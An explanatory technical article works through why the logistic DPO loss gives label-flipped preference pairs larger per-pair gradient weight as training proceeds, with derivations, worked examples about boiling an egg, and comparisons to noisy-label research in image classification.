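# Why the logistic direct preference optimization loss gives mislabeled pairs the largest gradient weight

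## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and flipped labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two answers is better. It is used late in the training of a chatbot, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good sample answers (supervised fine-tuning). Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. The older way to train on them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model that scores answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal by training directly on the comparisons with a single loss, of the kind used to train a yes-or-no classifier. The loss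 does not account for comparisons that were recorded the wrong way round.

### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B is "Ten minutes." If the annotator prefers A, A becomes the chosen response, y_w, and B the rejected response, y_l (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").

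The names y_w and y_l follow the label, even when the label is wrong. If the annotator meant to choose A but clicked on B, then B would be y_w and A would be y_l, and the rest of the record would be the same. Datasets usually don't record how sure the annotator was or what a second annotator would have said.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they come about. It takes one from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each response has a hidden reward r, a number for its quality, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

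p(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the model to learn rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. The paper likens the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

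So under this model, we should expect annotators to disagree even when they all report what they think. If A's reward exceeds B's by 2 in the egg example, about 881 out of 1,000 annotators prefer A, the fuller answer, and 119 prefer B, the short one.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy, π. Developers want a policy that earns high reward without drifting far from the model they started with. The standard objective is therefore the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a frozen reference policy, π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

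π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy takes the reference's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

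The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin:

m = β · [ log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ]

Putting m in place of the reward difference gives the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the recorded label: σ(m). The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability,

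loss = −log σ(m)

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with the policy's own log-ratios standing in for a reward model.

The reference policy is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and the policy starts as a copy of it, so every margin starts at zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy gives answer A twice the probability it had under the reference, and answer B a quarter of its reference probability. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used (they set 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts), a pair correctly labeled as preferring A has a margin of 0.1 × (log 2 + log 4), or about 0.21. A margin of 2 at this β needs a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. Long responses can reach that through small changes per token, because the log-probability of a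 response is a sum over its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time). For two responses of 100 tokens each, it is enough for every token of one to become about 10 percent more likely and every token of the other about 10 percent less likely.

The margin m measures how the policy has changed relative to the reference, not which response the policy is more likely to produce. Because "Ten minutes" is short, a language model may well give it a higher probability than the longer answer both before and after training. The margin can still be positive. For DPO, a policy contradicts a label when m is negative, meaning that training has moved the policy toward the rejected response relative to the reference.

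Swapping the two labels turns m into −m and changes nothing else. In the simplest case, annotators always prefer the better response, labels are wrong only when swapped by mistake, and the policy ranks the two responses correctly. If M is the absolute value of m, a clean (correctly labeled) pair then has m = M and a loss of log(1 + exp(−M)), while a flipped pair has m = −M and a loss of log(1 + exp(M)). The two losses differ by exactly M, so the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label grows without limit as the policy becomes more confident in the correct ranking. The slope of the loss at m also determines the pair's weight in the gradient.

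### Random flips

The simplest model of error gives every pair the same probability ε, the flip rate, of having its labels swapped, independently of the prompt, the responses and the annotator. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, adopt it as the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. They add that errors in image classification may affect one class more than another, but preference pairs have no separate classes because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, describe the same model as a mixture in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution and a share ε from flipped pairs. They require ε to be below one half. Above that, most labels would be backwards, and a learner with only the labels could not detect it.

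Random flips sit on top of Bradley-Terry. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers A, the probability that the dataset shows A as chosen is

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

The simulated annotators in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, draw a choice from a Bradley-Terry model and then reverse it with probability ε. However much better A is, the expected share of labels favoring A therefore cannot exceed 1 − ε. Christiano and colleagues built a similar limit into their reward model by assuming a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5 percent because half of all random answers are right. They argued that people make mistakes at a constant rate that does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did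 not explain why they chose 10 percent, and fits the constant to data instead.

The DPO loss has no such ceiling. It uses the Bradley-Terry model with no term for flipped labels, so σ(m) can get arbitrarily close to 1. When a label contradicts a confident policy, the loss therefore assigns that label a probability near 0, even though a 5 percent flip rate would produce such labels routinely.

### Three labels that look alike

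Suppose the dataset shows B, "Ten minutes," as the chosen answer about the egg. There are at least three ways this could have happened.

The pair may be flipped, meaning that the annotator preferred A but a wrong click, a misread instruction or a mix-up of two columns in processing reversed the label.

The annotator may instead have wanted a short answer and chosen it deliberately. Bradley-Terry predicts that such minority choices will occur regularly, and they make it possible to estimate A's advantage as 2 rather than 20 with the logistic loss. If every annotator always chose A, the loss would keep falling as m grew and would have no finite minimum for that pair. A minority choice is a clean pair by definition, yet its margin is negative whenever the policy ranks the two responses as the majority does.

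The last possibility is a tie. If the two answers had been "Ten minutes" and "About ten minutes," an annotator with no preference who had to pick one would have picked at random. Neither label would be wrong, and flipping one would do no harm on average, because the flipped label would be just as random. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie and recorded it as half a vote for each side. They left out comparisons that people said they could not make. Text datasets usually allow no ties, according to *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024).

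The ratio of slips to real minority choices depends on how strong the true preference is. With the same 1,000 annotators, a reward difference of 2 and a flip rate of 10 percent, about 195 labels favor B. Of these, 88 are slips by people who preferred A, and 107 are correct labels from people who preferred B. In general, the ratio is ε/(1 − ε) times the exponential of the reward difference, which gives about 6 at a difference of 4 and about 0.3 at a difference of 1. A label that contradicts the true preference is therefore probably an error only when that preference is strong.

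In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label records the true preference rather than its opposite. A faithful record has w = 1, a reversed one w = 0, and a tie w = ½. They also prove a limit on how well anyone can tell a reversed record from a faithful one. Even someone who knew the true reward difference d, and who thought the two equally likely beforehand, would misjudge a single label with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). In the egg example, that probability is 12 percent.

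The literature often uses "noise" for all of these cases. Gao and colleagues call a preference noisy if it disagrees with the order given by a trusted reward model, so their definition covers both Bradley-Terry minority choices and labeling slips. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and tests its method on both labels flipped at a fixed rate ε and "uncertain" labels, which are less likely to be reversed as the reward difference grows.

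### How many labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences commonly cite a noise rate of 20 to 40 percent. Liang and colleagues do so, citing Gao and colleagues among others. Gao and colleagues' table of noise rates has one entry for human annotators, 19 to 37 percent, which they attribute to crowd workers. That entry comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers. Two people comparing the same answers agreed 81 percent of the time when both named a winner, and 63 percent of the time when ties counted too. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37. These are rates of disagreement between two capable readers, and nobody established which of them, if either, was wrong.

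Disagreement also overstates the error rate because a mistake by just one of two annotators can cause it. If independent mistakes were the only cause, a flip rate of about 11 percent would make two annotators disagree 19 percent of the time. The estimated flip rate would be lower if some disagreements came from differences of taste, and higher if both annotators made some of the same mistakes.

Annotators often disagree about which response is better because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in 39 percent of one and 24 percent of the other. When they sorted samples of these cases by hand, more than 75 percent of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. Faults in a response, which one annotator might have missed or minded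 less, played a part in 14 percent of the cases in the first dataset and 24 percent in the second. Individual annotators can also be inconsistent. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. Some of those gaps may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

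*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong labels more directly by auditing Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of some 160,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. The method picks out a small share of suspicious pairs, and an AI arbitrator then judges whether each label is reversed. Aligned models disagreed with the human label on 73 to 83 percent of the test pairs that the arbitrator confirmed as errors, and on 87 to 95 percent when arbitrators from three model families were unanimous. Some labels are therefore very probably wrong, but the audit doesn't give a flip rate for the whole dataset because it selects suspicious pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues repeat a figure of over 25 percent "inconsistent" feedback for the whole dataset, but inconsistent feedback isn't necessarily wrong. A true flip rate of 5, 10 or 15 percent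 would fit this evidence.

Since the flip rate of real data is unknown, experimenters add flips themselves. Liang and colleagues reversed 20 or 40 percent of the labels in existing datasets, on top of any existing errors. If 10 percent of the labels were wrong to begin with, reversing a random 20 percent brings the total to 26 percent rather than 30, because some of the reversals correct labels that were already wrong. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model to set the true order of every pair, then corrupted those labels at a known rate. The "true" order in their data is therefore only that reward model's ranking.

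## How the loss sets the weight of one pair's gradient

Training updates the policy's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is a vector that depends on the two responses, multiplied by a number that depends only on the margin. This number is the gradient weight, and it explains why a flipped pair can affect the update more than a clean one.

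### Differentiating the loss

The loss for one pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

The last step uses the symmetry of the logistic function, 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m). Next comes the gradient of the margin with respect to the policy's parameters. The margin contains four log-probabilities, but two of them belong to the frozen reference policy, so they drop out:

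∇m = β · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The chain rule multiplies the two results:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Lambert goes through the same steps in *Lecture 6* of an online course on training language models with human feedback. The original paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives the correct formula in its main text, but its appendix swaps the two responses inside σ. The swapped version would give the largest weight to the pairs that the policy already ranks as labeled.

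The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. The bracket is the direction in parameter space that most steeply raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Because the margin depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, it can grow even when the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. The reference policy does not appear in the bracket, so it affects the gradient only through the weight.

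### The weight at different margins

| Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Unlike the loss, the weight has an upper limit of 1, so no pair can have more than twice the weight it has at a margin of zero.

Suppose two answers are about 100 tokens each and β = 0.1. Training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 relative to the reference and lowered that of the rejected answer by 15. The margin is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and the weight is 0.12. Swapping the labels without changing the policy makes the margin −2 and the weight 0.88. The pair's gradient is then 7.4 times as large and points in the opposite direction.

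The weight ratio of a flipped pair to a clean pair with the same margin size M is σ(M)/σ(−M) = e^M, which is e² at M = 2 and about 55 at M = 4. The ratio grows mostly because the clean pair's weight falls. Between M = 0 and M = 4, the flipped pair's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.98, while the clean pair's weight falls to one twenty-eighth of its starting value.

### Why the weight exists

The weight follows from maximum likelihood. The policy assigns probability σ(m) to the recorded label and σ(−m) to the opposite label. The weight, σ(−m), is therefore a prediction error, as in ordinary logistic regression.

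Weighting each label by this error keeps the policy's margin from growing past the true reward difference, as the 1,000 annotators' comparisons of the two answers about boiling an egg show. With a true reward difference of 2, 881 annotators chose the fuller answer and 119 chose the short one. Suppose the policy's margin in favor of the fuller answer is also 2. Each of the 881 labels pushes that margin up with weight 0.119, for a total of 105. Each of the 119 labels pushes it down with weight 0.881, also for a total of 105, so training stops at the true difference. At a margin of 1, the totals would be 237 up and 87 down, so the margin would keep growing. If the minority labels had smaller weights, the policy would become more certain than the annotators are. The loss weights a flipped label like any other minority choice.

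If the weight were constant, the 881 labels would outweigh the 119 at every margin, and the margin would keep growing throughout training.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the weight differently, annotating it in their formula as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong." They report that a naive version without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the lowering term. When that coefficient is 1, the baseline's gradient is the DPO direction with a constant weight. They used the baseline in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, but left it out of the summarization and dialogue experiments because its output there was mostly meaningless. The two sample summaries they show from it, both of Reddit posts, consist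 almost entirely of the word "when." They attribute this failure to minimizing the rejected response's likelihood without constraint.

This result supports only part of the weight curve. Removing the weight removes both its fall toward zero on pairs that the policy already ranks as labeled and its rise above 0.5 on pairs that the policy contradicts. Unconstrained minimization results from losing the fall, because the optimizer keeps pushing down a rejected response that has already become very unlikely. A weight that fell in the same way for positive margins but stayed at 0.5 for negative ones would also prevent this. The baseline drops the reference policy as well, since the reference acts only through the weight. The experiment therefore shows that training needs something to limit how far it pushes down rejected responses, but leaves open whether contradicted pairs need a weight above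 0.5.

Another argument for the larger weight is faster convergence. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO converged faster than the paper's own method, and attributes this to DPO giving pairs more weight the more wrongly the policy orders them. If the labels are right, it makes sense for the pairs that the policy still gets wrong to contribute more to each step.

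"Wrong" here means in conflict with the label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) word this more carefully in *Provably Robust DPO*, writing that the weight is higher when the implicit reward orders the *observed* preferences incorrectly. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that strong updates on pairs whose labels the implicit reward contradicts help when labels are good and plentiful, but that mislabeled pairs are likely to be among those that receive them.

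### What β does

β appears twice in the gradient. As a factor in front, it scales every pair's gradient equally. This matters little in practice, because the usual optimizers (Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, and many later papers AdamW) divide each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size, which largely cancels a common factor.

The margin is β times the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, so a larger β makes the gradient weights of different pairs spread out faster as the policy moves away from the reference model. The table uses the pair from the worked example, whose log-ratios differ by 20.

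| β | Margin size M | Weight if clean | Weight if flipped | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for their DPO runs, so even the smallest of these values is in use. At 0.01, this much movement leaves DPO's gradient weight nearly constant.

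The table holds the policy's movement fixed, but a policy trained with a small β is free to move further. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the optimum for a pair whose chosen response a share p of annotators prefer:

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives an optimal margin of log(p/(1 − p)), which does not depend on β. For the egg question, this margin is 2. To reach it, the two log-ratios must differ by 4 at β = 0.5, by 20 at β = 0.1 and by 200 at β = 0.01. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive an optimum with the same exponent 1/β without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, though they assume that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other.

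So β would have no effect on the final spread of weights if training always reached the optimum, but real training stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues measured how often several published models and the ideal solution gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The share was 42 percent for two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, Zephyr and Tulu 2, and about 99 percent for the ideal solution at a middling β. A difference of 200 between log-ratios also requires a large change in the model. For two responses of 100 tokens each, every token of one would have to become 2.7 times as likely, and every token of the other 2.7 times less likely. In a short run with a small β, most weights will therefore stay near 0.5 and the weight ratio near 1.

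### Disagreement counts from the reference

Every margin starts at zero, so every pair, flipped or clean, has a weight of exactly 0.5 at the first step. This holds even without supervised fine-tuning if the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, as in the DPO runs that *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes with the open-source libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, argue that giving every pair the same starting weight wastes data. They train a policy once, then train the initial model again with the first run's result as the reference. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, by 2.5 points on average. The formula for the margin implies that, if β is the same in both runs, a pair that ended the first run with margin m starts the second with margin −m. A flipped pair that ended at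 −2, because the first policy disagreed with its label, therefore starts again at +2 with a weight of 0.12, while a clean pair that ended at +2 starts again at −2 with a weight of 0.88. The second run would give clean pairs more weight at first, but only to the extent that the first run had not already learned the flipped labels.

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, including the many pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues computed how three reference models rank the responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. Even the best of the three, which had already gone through preference training, ranked the rejected response higher in about 45 percent of pairs.

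When the reference prefers the rejected response, the weight can fall long before the policy prefers the chosen one. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with β = 1, the reference's log-probability is 3 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. The margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12, but the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Chen and colleagues give the general condition. If the reference's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by c, the policy ranks the pair as labeled only once the margin reaches βc. With c = 30 and β = 0.1, the required margin is 3, and the weight there is below 0.05. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference had ranked against the label had changed order by the point of lowest validation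 loss. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that training can get stuck in this state, where the loss keeps falling but the policy still prefers the rejected response.

This is a defect if the label is correct but a mild protection if the label is flipped, because the gradient fades before the policy has adopted the wrong order. To fix the defect, Yuan and colleagues treat the reference's preference as zero whenever it opposes the label, which in their example would raise the weight at the first step from 0.5 to 0.95. They acknowledge that their method may amplify the noise when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

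A mislabeled pair gains weight only when the policy favors the true order more strongly than the reference does, and that shift has to come from training on other pairs. A decent reference is therefore not enough to give mislabeled pairs strong updates, although Houliston and colleagues expect it to be.

### The size of the direction factor

The length of a pair's gradient is β times the weight times the length of the direction vector. Swapping the labels reverses this vector but doesn't change its length, so for one pair of texts and one state of the policy, the ratio of the gradient lengths under the two labelings is exactly e^M. Two different pairs can have direction vectors of very different lengths, so the ratio of their gradient lengths may differ from the ratio of their weights.

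Long responses tend to have larger gradients than short ones because every token adds its own term. Surprising text also produces larger gradients than predictable text. Houliston and colleagues write the gradient of log π as ∇π/π and conclude that updates are stronger for responses that are already improbable. This effect has a limit for each token because ∇π shrinks along with π. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its raw score (the number that the model turns into a probability) is 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token that the model gave a 99 percent chance and 0.99 for one that it gave a 1 percent chance.

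If two responses begin with the same words, the gradients of those tokens are identical and cancel in the bracket, so they add nothing to the direction vector. Two long answers that differ only in the last sentence can therefore have a shorter direction vector than two short answers with nothing in common.

The two responses in a pair may also contribute unequally to its gradient. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm amplifies changes in the rejected response as its probability falls. Lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the margin as much as raising the chosen response's from 0.40 to 0.80. In a flipped pair, the rejected response is the better answer, so where this amplification occurs, the update mostly makes the better answer less likely.

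Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how much one small step changes a response's log-probability. The change is proportional to the gap between how often the response truly wins its comparisons and how often the policy predicts it will, multiplied by the square of the gradient's length. The length is squared because it affects both the size of the step and the response's sensitivity to that step, so at the same prediction error, the log-probability of a response with twice the gradient length changes four times as much. The formula leaves out how updating one response affects another, but in their experiment, a single step on one pair also made a response similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely.

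A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large gradient. Suppose a flipped pair of short answers has a weight of 0.88 and a direction vector of length 1, and a clean pair of long answers has a weight of 0.12 and a direction vector of length 10. The clean pair has the larger gradient, with a length of 1.2 compared with 0.88 before both are multiplied by the common factor β.

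## Why flipped pairs gain weight as training proceeds

At the first step, every pair has a weight of 0.5. Flipped pairs come to outweigh clean ones once the policy has learned something from the clean majority. The simplest example leaves out differences between direction vectors by using a dataset with only one pair of texts, the two answers about boiling an egg, repeated in 1,000 records. This time every annotator prefers the fuller answer, but a fraction ε of the records have their labels swapped. With ε = 0.1, there are 900 clean records and 100 flipped ones.

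### One margin size for all pairs

Because the texts are identical, all 1,000 records share one margin size, M. As before, a clean record has weight σ(−M) and a flipped one σ(M), a ratio of e^M. Multiplying each weight by the number of records that have it gives the flipped records' share of the total weight:

share = ε · σ(M) / (ε · σ(M) + (1 − ε) · σ(−M)) = ε · e^M / (ε · e^M + 1 − ε)

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by σ(−M).

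Clean and flipped records push M in opposite directions, because swapping the labels reverses the direction vector. The net pull on M, averaged over all records, is the clean weight minus the flipped weight. Since σ(M) and σ(−M) add up to 1, it simplifies:

(1 − ε) · σ(−M) − ε · σ(M) = σ(−M) − ε

For a flip rate of 10 percent, these formulas give:

| M | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Weight ratio | Flipped pairs' share of total weight | Net pull |
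|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.02 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 50% | 0 |

The flipped records' share of the total weight grows fivefold, from 10% to 50%, although their number stays the same. Between the first row and the last, the combined weight of the 100 flipped records rises from 50 to 90, while that of the 900 clean records falls from 450 to 90.

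The two weights separate fastest at the beginning. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the slope of the weight as −σ(m)σ(−m), which is steepest at a margin of zero. By M = 1, each weight has moved more than halfway to its value at M = 2.2.

### Where the pull stops

The net pull is zero when σ(−M) = ε, which means

M = log((1 − ε) / ε)

With 10 percent flips, M settles at log 9, or about 2.2. At that point each flipped record has nine times the gradient weight of a clean one, but there are nine clean records for every flipped one, so the two groups cancel. If M rose higher, the flipped records would outweigh the clean ones and training would lower it again.

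Once M is above zero, each flipped pair has more gradient weight than each clean pair, so flipped pairs "dominate" the gradient only in this per-pair sense. As a group, the flipped pairs in this model start with much less total weight than the clean pairs and match them only at the point where training stops, so the policy never learns the wrong order. The flipped pairs do keep M from growing past 2.2, whereas with clean labels alone it would keep growing.

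The stopping point falls sharply as the flip rate rises, from 2.9 with 5 percent flips to 1.4 with 20 percent and 0.4 with 40 percent. At those points, a single flipped pair has 19, 4 and 1.5 times the weight of a clean one. A flipped pair can therefore eventually outweigh a clean one by more when flips are rarer.

A real run may end long before this point, especially if β is small. If training ends at M = 1, the flipped pairs have reached 23 percent of the total weight.

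Disagreement among annotators also moves the stopping point. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the best margin for DPO is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the dataset records a given response as chosen. If annotators are unanimous, q is 1 − ε and the formula gives the stopping point above. In the earlier version of the egg example, 881 of 1,000 annotators preferred the fuller answer. A 10 percent flip rate lowers that answer's share of the labels from 88 to 80 percent and the best margin from 2 to 1.42. Liang and colleagues prove the matching result for probabilities, which is that flips move the optimal prediction a fraction 2ε of the way toward one half, or a fifth of the way in this example.

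In this version, flipped records have only 23 percent of the total weight when training stops. Most of the downward pull comes from the 107 correctly recorded minority choices, each of which has the same weight as a flipped record that favors the short answer. There are 88 such flipped records.

One experiment fits the smaller net pull, but it can't confirm the shape of the weight curve. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports training with DPO for one epoch after swapping 10 or 30 percent of the pairs. The more pairs were swapped, the more slowly the policy moved away from the reference. The model predicts this because the net pull at the first step is 0.5 − ε, which is 0.5 for clean data, 0.4 with 10 percent flips and 0.2 with 30 percent. But a constant weight of 0.5 would give the same three numbers. The slower start shows that opposite labels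 cancel, which would happen under any loss that gives all pairs equal weight at first.

### When the policy can fit pairs one by one

Real datasets contain thousands of different pairs, and a large model can learn a single pair from details that occur nowhere else. The shared margin then breaks down. A linear approximation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* helps to show how. In it, a vector v describes how the policy differs from the reference, and each pair has a vector δ, the difference between the features of its chosen and rejected responses. The margin of a pair is β times the dot product of v and δ. One training step on pair j, with learning rate η, adds ηβσ(−m_j)δ_j to v. The margin of any other pair i therefore changes by

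ηβ² · σ(−m_j) · (δ_i · δ_j)

A step on a pair always raises that pair's own margin, because the dot product of δ with itself is positive. It also raises the margins of pairs with a similar δ and lowers the margins of pairs with an opposite δ. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its δ, so training on clean pairs lowers the margin of a flipped pair that resembles them, while training on the flipped pair itself raises it.

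Suppose that every δ has two parts. The first is common to all pairs and captures whatever generally makes the better answer better, but it points the other way in flipped pairs. The second is private to each pair, such as a rare name or an odd turn of phrase, and has the same length in every pair. The common part grows first because all pairs contribute to it, while each private part grows only through steps on its own pair. The shared-margin model describes this stage well.

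When the pull on the common part has nearly stopped, the private parts continue to grow. With 10 percent flips, those of flipped pairs grow nine times as fast, because flipped pairs weigh nine times as much. If the common part adjusts quickly enough to stay close to balance, the factor of nine persists for the rest of training, and it fixes the clean weight for any given flipped weight:

| Stage | Clean margin | Flipped margin | Weight of a clean pair | Weight of a flipped pair |
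|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Common part in balance | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Flipped pairs halfway learned | 2.8 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.50 |
| Flipped pairs memorized | 4.3 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.12 |

The weight of clean pairs falls from the start, while the weight of flipped pairs rises at first and then falls once the policy begins to reproduce their labels. By the last row, the policy agrees with every label in the dataset, right or wrong, and hardly any gradient remains. From the second row on, the gradients of clean and flipped pairs nearly cancel in the common direction, so most of the remaining training fits individual pairs. How much this changes answers to new prompts depends on what else the components specific to each pair affect.

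### Early learning and memorization in image classification

Researchers had described the same sequence in image classifiers before DPO existed. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs, but later it switched to predicting their wrong labels.

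Liu and colleagues also proved that a much simpler model behaves this way. Their data are two clouds of points. With probability Δ, they replace a point's label with the result of a fair coin toss, so each label has a Δ/2 chance of being flipped. A linear classifier learns to separate the clouds by minimizing the logistic loss, so its gradient weights follow the same kind of curve as DPO's. The data have almost as many dimensions as points, so the classifier can fit every wrong label.

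At the start, all points have similar gradient weights, and the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of the gradient. During this phase, the share of mislabeled points that the classifier assigns to their true cloud rises from about half to more than 99.9 percent. Meanwhile, the weights of correctly labeled points shrink and those of mislabeled points grow. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier eventually fits all the labels, including the wrong ones.

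The theorem guarantees only a small shift in the coefficients, which start at around 1 and lie between 0 and 2, twice the range of DPO's gradient weight. By the end of the early phase, their mean square has fallen by at least 0.05 for clean points and risen by at least 0.05 for mislabeled ones. According to the paper, the gradients of wrong labels soon become dominant, but the theorem doesn't compare the total gradients of the two groups.

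Their experiment with a modified loss is better evidence that the late gradients matter. They added a term based on the network's earlier predictions, which keeps the gradients of clean examples from vanishing and offsets those of mislabeled ones. With 40 percent of labels flipped, the term raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9 to 89.2 percent.

### How far the pattern carries over to DPO

DPO runs are often too short for the policy to memorize flipped pairs, which normally takes more than one pass over the data. Many runs last a single epoch, so the policy sees each pair once. When training reaches a flipped pair, the pair's margin reflects only what the policy has learned from other pairs. The weight can already be large at that point, but the policy cannot have memorized the pair unless it has seen near-duplicates with the same error.

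*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes a problem with Bradley-Terry reward models, which are closely related to DPO policies. These models memorized so heavily that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data, so Cohere limited the first stage of training to one epoch. A reward model is not a DPO policy, and Cohere did not examine mislabeled pairs separately, so this shows only that models can memorize preference pairs quickly.

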